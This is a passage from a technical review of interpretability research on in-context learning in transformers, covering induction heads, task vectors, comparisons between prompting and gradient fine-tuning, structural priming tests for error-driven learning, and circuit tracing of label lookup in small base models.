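Transition counting uses an induction head that averages over all matches instead of copying from one. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and adds that state to its own residual stream. In A B A B B A, the second and fourth positions then both hold "B, preceded by A". In the second layer, the last position uses its own state, A, as a query against these stored predecessors. It matches the second and fourth positions and averages their states. Both are B, so the raw estimate of the probability of B is 1, which the last MLP can lower towards 0.75.

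Recognition by transitions starts in the same way. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbours into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence instead of searching for matches. Gibson and colleagues call this average a task vector. The second MLP combines it with the current state to produce the recognised chain's transition probabilities, which are stored in the weights.

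The first MLP is essential because a plain average of linear codes would lose the information about pairs. The sequences A B A B A B A B and A A B B A A B B contain the same number of As and Bs, and differ only in which state follows which. Averaging the pair vectors works because each pair's evidence adds to the log odds. Every change in the example adds log 3, and every repeat adds log ½.

To trace these circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a graph with 23 connections. They replaced the vector passing along one connection with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections that mattered, cut all the others at once, and then tried adding and removing single connections. The small circuits preserved most of the network's behaviour. However, the recognition circuit needed considerably more connections at K = 64 and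 K = 128, so the simple diagram is incomplete for those values.

A patching experiment gives more direct evidence for the task vector. Moving the vector from one sequence to another made the network apply the first sequence's chain to the second sequence's current state. In the example, inserting the task vector from B B B B B A into A B A B B A should change the answer from 0.59 to 0.26. Patching still worked at K = 64 and K = 128. When K was small enough, linear decoders recovered the chain's identity from task vectors better than expected, but they never did so for the transition counts. The network therefore seems to store which chain it has recognised rather than a compressed copy of the sequence's statistics.

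### The count table as an associative memory

The induction head's calculation is the Hebbian memory from the earlier sections. Each transition is a pair whose key is the earlier state and whose value is the state that follows. If every state has its own coordinate, adding up the products of values and keys gives a table of counts:

| Next state | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

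A query with A reads out the first column, and the softmax divides that column by its total. The network does not need to build the table, because attention computes the required column directly from the stored positions.

Least-squares regression of the next state on the current one gives the same answer. Different states have orthogonal keys, so the correction for overlapping keys reduces to dividing each column by its total. One gradient step from zero gives the columns before this division. Scaling the columns for A and B correctly then requires a separate learning rate for each state, because A has two successors here and B has three.

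Calling this a gradient step adds little. No prediction error passes from one part of the circuit to another, and with orthogonal keys there is no interference for error correction to remove. The term would lead to a new prediction only if it meant online updates with a fixed step size. Suppose the successors of A are B, B and A, in that order. Starting from zero, a delta rule with a step size of ½ gives B a value of 0.375. If the order is A, B, B, it gives 0.75. Counting and an induction head that attends equally to all matches both give ⅔ for either order.

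The match does not have to be exact in networks that use longer contexts. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes soft matching as a smoothed estimate over contexts that match only partly. Soft matching makes the induction head more like the kernel smoother, but the head still reads from stored examples.

The recognition circuit can also be described in terms of gradient-like updates. In a common form of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent, each step multiplies a set of weights instead of adding to them. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) applies this idea to in-context learning. Bayes' rule has the same form, because each observed transition multiplies the weight of every stored chain by the probability that chain gives to that transition. But these steps only change the network's estimate of which stored chain is present.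 They don't fit new transition probabilities, so they can't let the network learn an unfamiliar chain.

The Markov task also shows a weakness in the behavioural evidence for fast association in VSML. VSML was confident after seeing one labelled digit, which was reasonable because a digit has only one correct label. In a random chain with ten states, a single observed transition should raise the probability of that successor only to (1 + 1)/(1 + 10), or 18%. An associative memory followed by a suitable output layer can produce either response. A learner's confidence after one example therefore depends on how noisy its training tasks were, as well as on how it stores examples.

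### Why the number of chains matters

Two thresholds in K separate the phases. Below the lower threshold, about 94 chains, the network never forms an induction head. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between circuits. Memorising takes longer with more chains, while the time needed to form an induction head hardly depends on K. Whichever circuit starts predicting well first reduces the remaining error, which weakens the training signal for the other circuit.

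They tested this explanation by changing how fast each competing mechanism was learned. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous state tenfold, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain raised the threshold about tenfold. Both results are what a race would produce. Near the threshold, whether a network formed an induction head at all depended on the random seed.

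The induction head appears abruptly because its two parts, a first layer that stores predecessors and a second layer that matches on them, are of little use without each other. In a simplified network, Gibson and colleagues found weak statistical biases that push training toward both parts. For example, in a random chain the state from two steps ago is slightly more likely than usual to come next. Their theory predicts that, for a fixed sequence length N, the waiting time grows as N/log N. Simulations with plain gradient descent matched this prediction, but it failed with the rotary position encoding used in their main transformer.

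The upper threshold relates to how many chains a network can store. Between the two thresholds, a network first learns transition counting but eventually switches to recognition, and the switch takes longer as K grows. Extrapolating these delays gives a threshold of about 7,000 chains, above which the network should never switch. A separate extrapolation from the share of chains memorised gives about 5,000. Both figures are estimates, because a network that hasn't switched yet might still do so later.

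In a reduced model of the recognition circuit, the limit depended mainly on the size of the task vector and the depth of the second MLP, which turns a recognised chain into its probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from that MLP lowered the limit about tenfold. The reduced model could also learn to generalise without an induction head. It matched transition counting when it had enough chains and a task vector with about 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair of states. Good predictions on new chains therefore don't prove that a network uses an induction head.

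### Predicting the strategy from loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict which strategy a network adopts without looking at its weights. They trained transformers on three tasks: estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn, linear regression, and classification with two labels. For each task they defined a memorising predictor, which knows the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, which knows only the distribution they came from. In regression, the memorising predictor averages the training tasks' weight vectors, giving more influence to those that fit the examples better, and the generalising predictor is ridge regression.

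They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. C_M and C_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data that each needs. They fit the constants α, β and γ to the outputs of trained networks.

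Memorising usually gives the lower training loss, but it is more complex because it must store every task. Suppose α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.04, and the complexity term is 6. After 10,000 steps, η is 4 − 6 = −2, which gives memorising a weight of 12%. After 40,000 steps, η is 8 − 6 = 2, and the weight is 88%. The two predictors have equal weight at 22,500 steps. If more tasks doubled the complexity term without changing ΔL, reaching that point would take four times as long, or 90,000 steps.

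Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that this time grows faster than the number of tasks, although their last two measurements departed from the predicted curve. Across all their settings, the model explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions and matched 92% of the classification networks' answers. Wider MLPs memorised more, which the model represented with a smaller penalty on complexity.

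This is a good account of when behaviour changes, but it reveals little about the mechanism. Ridge regression can be computed by gradient steps or solved directly, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. It also has trouble with Gibson and colleagues' networks, where slowing one part of training moves the boundary without changing the compressed size of either predictor. The fitted constants might absorb this shift, but the formula wouldn't predict it. The tests covered only sequences from the training tasks, and only settings in which two predictors explain most of the behaviour.

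In the regression experiments, the networks that learned in a gradient-like way had trained on thousands or millions of functions. A network that trains for long enough on only a few functions may learn to recognise them instead, so the regression results may not hold when task diversity is low. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar dependence on task diversity in a model simple enough to analyse. With 10 training tasks, further training raised the loss on new tasks, whereas with 100 it steadily lowered it.

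### Two mechanisms in one sequence

A single network can also use different mechanisms for neighbouring predictions. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on several interleaved series of five-number vectors. In each series, the same hidden matrix turns every vector into the next. A label marks the beginning of each segment, and the labels change meaning from one training sequence to the next. When an earlier series resumes, the network can predict its first vector only by using the label. After that, the vectors themselves are usually enough to identify the series.

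Daniels and colleagues separated these two sources of information by swapping the label for that of another series. The first prediction then followed the wrong label, but the later predictions hardly changed. In another test, they made all the series reach the same vector at the point where one of them resumed. The network predicted that vector correctly and then failed on the next one. With two series, its error on this second prediction rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1, although the label still identified the right series.

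The network predicts the first vector using recall by label and mostly infers later ones from observations. But late in training, a label that hadn't appeared before also disrupted the later predictions, as if a new series had begun. The ability to continue a series from observations developed first, and recall by label emerged abruptly later in training.

The researchers then searched for the smallest set of connections that could make each prediction. Of about 33,000 connections, they found 200 for the first vector and 40 for the second, with no overlap. The first circuit had an error of 0.01 on its own task and 0.64 on the other, and the second had an error of 0.02 on its own task and 0.32 on the other. They searched with only one arrangement of series, and other sets of connections might also work, but each circuit's large error on the other task shows that it is specialised.

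Recall by label is fast association in a clear sense, because the network binds an arbitrary label to a series after one segment. The network also has to apply the right matrix to the last vector, so it does more than retrieve a stored vector. The experiments don't establish how it estimates that matrix, so part of the process could still resemble regression.

Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap in OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion weights whose training checkpoints are public. They gave it two examples of English-to-Spanish translation, labeling the languages X and Y. Accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped at about 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. The gap disappeared when they used the languages' names as labels. Before the jump, the model could already begin a translation, but it had not yet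 learned to infer from two examples that the arbitrary labels meant it should translate.

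## Pretrained language models compared with gradient training

Developers don't train language models on explicit regression or labelling tasks, so the results from small networks may not carry over to them. A direct test is to give a language model some examples in its prompt, train a copy of the model on those examples by gradient descent, and compare the two. Most of these comparisons date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are small by today's standards. They are now mainly of historical interest. The first made a strong claim, and later ones found serious problems with its evidence. Newer work uses a test from psycholinguistics to look for signs that a model corrects errors, without matching it to a particular training run.

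### The claim that a prompt fine-tunes the model

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a new task. Their argument starts with an attention layer that reads both the examples and the text of the query. Without the softmax, its output is a sum over positions, which splits into two parts:

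output = W₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + ΔW) q, where ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

W₀ comes from the query text alone, and the sum runs over the tokens of the examples, so the examples have the same effect as adding ΔW to a weight matrix. Dai and colleagues call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients" because error signals serve as the values when gradient descent is written as attention.

But ΔW is simply a Hebbian memory, and the algebra holds whether or not the values are errors.

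The experiments were the more original part of the paper. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification datasets. They ran each model with up to 32 examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned the same model on those examples and ran it without them in the prompt. To make the comparison fair, they let fine-tuning change only the matrices that produce keys and values, kept the examples in the same order, and took one step per example. They then listed the shared examples, order and focus on attention as similarities between the two methods, although their own setup had guaranteed all three.

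In-context learning and fine-tuning differed widely in accuracy. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. Dai and colleagues instead emphasised that in-context learning corrected most of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected (86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one). But the smaller model averaged 75.5% accuracy in context across the six datasets, so it would have got many of these queries right anyway. On SST-2, its in-context accuracy was no higher on the queries that fine-tuning had corrected (91.8%) than on all queries (92.7%).

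The other measures compare changes inside the model. For each layer, the researchers computed how the prompt and fine-tuning each changed the attention output at the last token, then took the cosine similarity between the two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. Fine-tuning also made the attention weights within the query text more like those of in-context learning, raising their similarity from 0.34 to 0.44 in the smaller model. The two methods' rankings of the example tokens were somewhat similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.2.

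A similarity of 0.2 is well above chance for vectors with thousands of entries, but only 4% of one change's squared length lies along the other. Random changes are also a weak baseline, because they usually make a model worse. The prompt and the fine-tuning both move the model towards the right labels, and this alone could make the two changes point in similar directions.

Dai and colleagues also used their gradient account to design a new kind of attention. Engineers often add momentum to gradient descent, which carries part of each update over to later steps. Dai and colleagues similarly added to the attention output a sum of past values in which older values count less. In models with 350 million weights, this raised average in-context accuracy on six datasets from 51.9% to 54.7%, which they took as support for the gradient account. However, the sum also gives recent tokens more weight,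 and they note that this can itself help language models.

### Weak measures and untrained models

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found flaws in both the measures and the baselines.

One flaw is that Dai and colleagues scaled every attention output to length 1 before computing how much it changed, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose two unrelated random changes each double the length of an output z. After rescaling, each new output contains only half of the original z, so both measured changes include the same loss of half of z. This shared part gives the two changes a similarity of 0.25, higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

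The measure for attention weights had a different problem, because it compared the weights themselves, which depend heavily on what the model does without any examples. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes in the weights instead. They also ran both measures on models with random parameters, which can't learn in context. The table gives averages over the five datasets for which they report all four comparisons.

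| Model and training method | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained model, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Untrained except for embeddings and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Trained model, layer-causal fine-tuning | 0.17 | 0.32 |

For attention outputs, the untrained models score at least as high as the trained one, so the similarity can't be evidence of a learning method that the model acquired in training. Deutch and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their measures in general, but it is less clear for attention weights, where the trained model scores higher on average, mostly because of one dataset.

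They also identified a reason why a forward pass can't fine-tune the whole model by backpropagation. Backpropagation starts from the error in the final prediction and works backwards, so the update to layer 5 depends on every layer above it. In a forward pass, layer 5 can only use what layers 1 to 4 have computed, so no error from the final layer can reach it, at this token or any later one.

Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a version of fine-tuning that has this limit too, called layer-causal gradient descent. They pass each layer's output directly through the model's final readout to get an early prediction of the next token, then use the error in that prediction to update only that layer. As the last row of the table shows, this version resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary fine-tuning did.

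The scores are still low, and the improvement has other possible explanations. The layer-causal updates were much larger than the ordinary ones, and Deutch and colleagues used the same untuned settings for both methods. The two updates also pointed in quite different directions, with a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets.

Their most useful distinction is between two meanings of "gradient descent". In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the forward pass adjusts a small linear model represented in the activations. Dai and colleagues instead compared the forward pass with gradient descent on the language model itself, whose gradients are far more complicated. The evidence against this second idea does not count against the first.

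### Order sensitivity and output distributions

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that showing a transformer *can* carry out gradient descent, or can learn to when trained only on regression tasks, provides little evidence about models trained on ordinary text.

Two of Shen and colleagues' other objections concern the weights in the theoretical constructions. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, whereas the real matrices have far fewer values near zero. The constructions also need very specific weights, but in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, Shen and colleagues found that in-context accuracy stayed about the same between training steps 310,000 and 380,000 while the weights kept changing.

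These objections rule out the exact matrices but not the algorithm. Rotating the space in which a transformer represents its tokens, and adjusting the matrices to match, removes the zeros without changing what the network computes. Many different weights can also implement the same procedure, so a change in weights doesn't imply a change in procedure. The rank of the matrices, which rotation doesn't change, would be a better test than the number of zeros.

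A more direct argument is that if in-context learning were equivalent to gradient descent, reordering the examples would affect both in the same way. Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news items with topic labels in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more than after fine-tuning on the same examples, and the pattern was similar in GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

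Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can take the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiments. Shen and colleagues had also tested SGD and Adam, which do depend on order, and found that in-context learning was still more sensitive. But they trained for 200 passes over the examples and measured the results only every 20 passes. Repeated passes bring a learner closer to a solution that fits all the examples, which reduces the effect of order, as Shen and colleagues observed. A prompt gives the model only one pass, so a single pass with larger steps would be a fairer comparison. Order sensitivity is also not evidence for lookup, because in a transformer only earlier examples can influence a given example, whatever the mechanism.

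Shen and colleagues then compared the output distributions of in-context learning and fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples from four datasets, fine-tuned it on the same examples at four learning rates, and counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared. As a baseline, they measured the same overlap between in-context learning runs with the examples in different orders. In-context learning consistently overlapped less with fine-tuning than with its own reordered runs. The gap remained when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, in case in-context learning resembles an update to a small part of the model, although they couldn't test every possible part.

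However, most pairs of fine-tuned models also had little overlap with each other when they differed in learning rate or training time. Since two models trained by gradient descent can score low on this measure, a low score between in-context learning and fine-tuning can't establish that in-context learning is something other than gradient descent.

The difference in how many examples each method needs is more persuasive. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached 42% accuracy on the news topics and 49% on SST-2. With 512 examples, accuracy rose to 69% and 75%, comparable to what in-context learning achieves with only a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model uses the examples partly to recognise a task it already knows. For instance, a prompt with three countries and their capitals shows the model which kind of answer to give, but doesn't teach it the capital of a fourth country. Brown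 and colleagues mentioned this kind of recognition in their footnote, and it would help explain why a few examples are enough. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis and concede that the universal version they tested may have been too strong.

### A test from psycholinguistics

All these comparisons depend on choosing the right version of gradient descent. Testing for any kind of error correction avoids this problem. If a learner corrects errors, a surprising example should change its later behaviour more than an expected one.

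Psycholinguists have used this idea to study how people choose between sentence structures. An English speaker can say "the doctor gave the judge a book", with a double object, or "the doctor gave a book to the judge", with a preposition. People tend to repeat whichever structure they have just encountered, which is called structural priming. Each verb also has its own bias toward one structure. "Give", for example, occurs more often with a double object. Priming is stronger when the first sentence uses its verb in the less usual structure, a pattern called the inverse frequency effect.

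One theory of priming holds that a structure stays active in memory for a while after use, which makes it easier to use again. The strength of this activation doesn't depend on the verb. A second theory holds that people predict what they will hear and adjust their expectations by an amount that depends on the error. Suppose a listener expects "give" to take a preposition 20% of the time and corrects a tenth of each error. Hearing the prepositional structure then shifts the listener's expectation by 8 percentage points, and hearing the double object shifts it by only 2. Only the error-driven theory predicts this difference. The delta rule differs from the Hebbian rule in the same way.

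Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, looked for the effect in GPT-2 and several models with about seven billion weights. They measured how much more probable a target sentence was after a sentence with the same structure than after one with the other structure. They then fitted a regression to 30,000 sentence pairs to find what predicts the strength of priming.

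More surprising first sentences primed more strongly, for both structures. Verb bias also affected priming, which was stronger when a verb that usually takes a preposition appeared with a double object. But the strongest predictor was repetition of words between the two sentences, including small words like "the" and "to", so simple copying also contributes to priming in these models. The regression explained only about a quarter of the variation.

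Jumelet and colleagues note that the effect could also come from the training text. People's writing shows inverse frequency effects, and language models learn to predict that writing, so a model could reproduce the pattern without computing any error. The researchers suggest testing this by controlling the training data.

In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) used the effect to test for error correction. They built 92,400 pairs of sentences from 22 verbs. The sentences in a pair share no words, which rules out copying. They also made a second set in which the recipient is a pronoun, as in "gave her a book". For each verb, they measured the model's bias towards the preposition, and then how likely it was to prefer the preposition in the second sentence.

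Under error correction, a verb with a stronger bias towards the preposition should *lower* this later preference, whichever structure the first sentence has. A first sentence with a preposition is then less surprising, so it shifts the preference less towards the preposition. One with a double object is more surprising, so it shifts the preference more towards the double object. Both slopes should therefore be negative. The table gives the slopes for sentences with pronouns, with 95% confidence intervals.

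| Model | After a prepositional sentence | After a double-object sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.011 (−0.049 to 0.072) | −0.007 (−0.058 to 0.044) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 (−0.043 to 0.065) | −0.037 (−0.090 to 0.015) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −0.020 (−0.067 to 0.026) | −0.086 (−0.126 to −0.045) |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.059 (−0.113 to −0.005) | −0.099 (−0.134 to −0.063) |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | −0.078 (−0.121 to −0.035) | −0.078 (−0.114 to −0.043) |

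Every model showed ordinary priming, but only the larger ones clearly showed the inverse frequency effect. When the sentences had no pronouns, the slopes for the Llama models and GPT-3 were also negative, but all the confidence intervals included zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models come closer to error-driven learning on sentence types that are common in their training data, such as those with pronouns.

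As a check, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small on single sentences. Both slopes were then negative, though only the slope after double-object sentences was clearly below zero. So the model shows signs of the effect when gradient descent changes its weights, but not when the sentence is in its prompt. For this model, the experiment is evidence against the equivalence.

The GPT-3 results also indicate how much of the priming is error-driven. If the later preference moved only by a fixed fraction of the error, the slope would be minus that fraction, and the gap between the two kinds of first sentence would equal it. The slope implies a fraction of about 0.08, but the gap is 0.18. On this simple linear model, a little under half of the priming depends on the error, and the rest is a constant boost like residual activation. This estimate is rough because noise in measuring verb bias would also flatten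 the slope. Psycholinguists have proposed a similar combination in people.

### Other learners that respond to surprise

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the larger models implicitly compute an error signal. They assume, following work in psycholinguistics, that only error-driven learning produces the inverse frequency effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Gradient-Based Learning?*, presented the same test as evidence about gradient-based learning. The later wording is more careful because gradient descent is only one kind of error-driven learning.

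Even the later wording is slightly too strong, because Bayesian inference predicts the effect without computing an error. Suppose a reader thinks a text's author is equally likely to favor prepositional sentences or not. With "give", an author who favors them uses the preposition 30% of the time and any other author 10%. With a verb that usually takes a preposition, the figures are 90% and 70%. Seeing "give" with a preposition raises the reader's probability that the author favors them from 50% to 75%, because such an author is three times as likely to write it. Seeing the other verb with a preposition raises it only to 56%, because most other authors would write that too. Either sentence makes the reader expect more prepositions with *every* verb, but the more surprising one has the larger effect.

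The effect counts against a simple Hebbian store that adds the same amount for every sentence and reads out the total. But a store that also divides by the total number of sentences can produce the effect. If 2 of the 10 sentences in memory are prepositional, adding another prepositional sentence raises the proportion from 20% to 27%. If 8 of the 10 are prepositional, adding another raises it only from 80% to 82%. The change in response therefore depends on how expected the example was, even though the store adds one each time. Gibson and colleagues' transition-counting networks work in much the same way.

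The human findings don't settle the matter either, because fewer than half of the studies that looked for this kind of surprise effect found it. In language models, the effect is good evidence that the response to an example depends on what the model expected. Determining whether the model produces this response by subtracting a prediction, weighing hypotheses or normalising counts requires examining its internal computation.

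### Editing verb bias inside the model

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error signal inside Llama models and tested whether it affects the models' choice of sentence structure. They used steering vectors, which are activations taken from a run with examples and added to a run without examples. To make the vectors, they gave the model several sentences with the same verb and structure and recorded the activations at the verb of the last one. They averaged over ten such sequences for each vector, which produced 2,200 vectors for 22 verbs and two structures. They then added each vector at the verb of an unrelated sentence.

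In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, vectors from layer 15 onwards produced ordinary priming for every verb, but vectors from layer 10 did not do so reliably. To test whether the vectors carried verb bias, the researchers fitted a regression to predict each verb's bias from its vector, then moved each vector along the direction it found. When they reversed the biases, so that a verb with a bias of 0.8 towards the preposition received 0.2, the relation between bias and later preference also reversed. When they gave all verbs the same bias, the differences between verbs disappeared. These results are much stronger evidence that the vectors carry verb bias than a successful probe would be.

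But the original vectors produced the opposite of the inverse frequency effect. Verbs with a stronger bias towards the preposition raised the later preference for it. This may be partly because the researchers recorded the activations at a verb when the model was about to predict that verb's structure, so the vectors contain the verb's usual preference. In the earlier experiment, the model processed the whole first sentence before a different verb appeared.

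In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues defined an error signal as the verb's bias minus the structure that occurred, coded as 1 for a preposition and 0 for a double object. A verb with a bias of 0.2 that appears with a preposition has an error of −0.8, and one with a bias of 0.9 has an error of −0.1. The vectors contained this error, and from layer 15 onwards, changing it shifted the model's later choices as an error-driven update would. But adding the unedited vectors did not shift the model's choices in this way.

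The researchers are cautious about this result because their error signal consists largely of information about which structure occurred, and because they took vectors only at the verb, before the model could see the structure of that last sentence. Vectors from other positions might behave differently. They suggest that steering vectors capture something like residual activation, while the error-driven part may work more like the implicit weight changes in Dherin and colleagues' theorem. But the theorem lets any effect of context be written as a weight change, so it doesn't identify where an error would arise. A more direct test would change the model's expectation for the verb while it reads the first sentence, without changing the sentence, and measure whether the priming becomes stronger or weaker.

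## Tracing and probing the mechanism inside pretrained language models

In 2026, two teams examined what happens inside pretrained language models as they learn from a prompt, and their descriptions seem to conflict. Gao and Gao traced how three models label sentences and found an associative lookup. Yijia Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, studied how models predict sequences of symbols and concluded that they make "gradient-descent-like" approximations. (This is not the Dai who compared prompts with fine-tuning in 2022.)

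### Induction heads and task vectors

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified induction heads as a copying mechanism that appears abruptly during training. It measured in-context learning as the drop in a model's loss between the 50th and the 500th token, which covers much more than learning a task from labelled examples. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their predictions on an artificial sequence task to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But copying doesn't depend on attention heads alone. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the MLP in the same layer as the strongest induction head harmed copying about as much as removing the head itself, or more.

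Other work found that a model can summarise a prompt's examples in a single vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that the model often needs only this vector and the query to produce the answer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry such a vector, and that inserting it into other text makes the model perform the task there. Choraria and colleagues averaged the change that examples cause in Llama-3-8B's activations and added this average to queries without examples. This gave about 86% accuracy on film reviews, compared with about 95% for the full prompt. However, the vector may only select an ability the model already has, whereas arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" require the model to learn a new pairing.

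### One prompt, layer by layer

Gao and Gao studied the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have had no further training to follow instructions. The layer numbers below are for Qwen, which has 36 layers.

When Qwen processes "bar" after the complaint about cold soup, about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 attend to the words of the complaint. They add the sentence's class to the residual stream at "bar", where it becomes the key of a memory slot. Gao and Gao call these heads "writers".

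The prompt ends with a new sentence, "I would not go back to that place", and an arrow. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the sentence's class at the arrow. About ninety "readers" in the upper layers compare this class with the classes in the slots. The slots that follow complaints match, so the readers copy "bar" to the arrow, and the last six layers turn this into a prediction.

Two further parts regulate the lookup, one of which is a gate. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a reader with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. It attends mostly to the first position in the prompt, known as an attention sink. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect when a label repeats, and later heads pool this information at the arrow. This signal lowers the sink's score, so more attention goes to the slots.

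The other part is a group of about two dozen "brakes", which lower the score of the most recent label. They are needed because the readers favour recent slots.

### Separating the keys from the values

If each slot's key is the class and its value is the label, swapping the labels should affect the answer through the values, and changing a sentence should affect it through the keys.

Gao and Gao tested this on pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect. They scored each answer by its margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other. Margins are in nats (natural-log units), so a margin of 2 nats means that the model treats the correct label as about seven times as probable as the other. They then copied only the keys, or only the values, from one prompt's label tokens into the other prompt. The table shows how the margin in Qwen changed when they patched the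 eight readers with the sharpest attention.

| Difference between the prompts | Full effect | Keys only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels exchanged everywhere | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Exchanging the labels and changing the sentence produce opposite patterns, as the lookup account predicts. The eight heads account for only part of each effect, but patching more layers supports the same conclusion for the labels. Patching the label tokens' values throughout layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels. For the changed sentence, patching the same layers reproduced −2.35 of the full −2.87 effect. The paper's text attributes that figure to the keys alone, but its results table lists it for keys and values together, so the comparison using the eight heads is clearer evidence.

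As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. The margin changed by only 0.08, and no patch from this prompt moved it by more than 0.06. So the answer depends on the class stored in the slot and hardly at all on the particular sentence.

They also note that one of their patches was uninformative. Copying the label tokens' keys and values at *every* layer reproduced the label exchange exactly, but this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. The patch therefore makes every other position compute what it would have computed in the other prompt.

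Some features, such as a word's third letter or whether it has an even or odd number, never became usable keys, however many examples the prompt contained. The model didn't represent these features linearly at the arrow. When Gao and Gao added a suitable signal by hand to the matching slots and the query, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. This shows that the readers can use a key once one is present, but not that the model could learn the rule, because Gao and Gao had to know which slots matched.

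### How the readers, gate and brakes contribute

Removing twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, whereas removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Removing any single reader changed the margin by at most 0.09 nats. In another experiment, Gao and Gao changed the class of the sentences and patched only the outputs of twenty readers at the arrow. When the labels were rare words, this reproduced 60% of the effect (−1.08 of −1.80 nats).

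The readers are numerous in part because each has a weak output. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven. When Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty readers and amplified the remaining three, the margin recovered only partly, so the removed readers evidently carry information that those three lack.

The gate affects how quickly the model appears to learn. It gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. But the model correctly retrieves a label that occurs only once if other labels in the prompt repeat, so it can bind a sentence class to a label after one exposure and still fail to use the association. A researcher who saw only the learning curve could easily mistake this for gradual learning.

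To test the gate, Gao and Gao added its signal to prompts in which no label repeated. In three strong readers, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching slots, while a random signal of the same size changed it by at most 0.2. Removing the signal only from the readers' queries reversed a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer. They have not identified how the rest of the effect reaches the answer.

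Removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing random heads raised it by 0.22. Removing the brakes also biased the model towards whichever label came last. Even with the brakes in place, reordering the examples changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts, although the average stayed the same. Shen and colleagues had treated this sensitivity to order as evidence against gradient descent. In this circuit, it comes from readers that give recent slots more weight, without needing a stored estimate that changes with each example.

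### How complete is the circuit?

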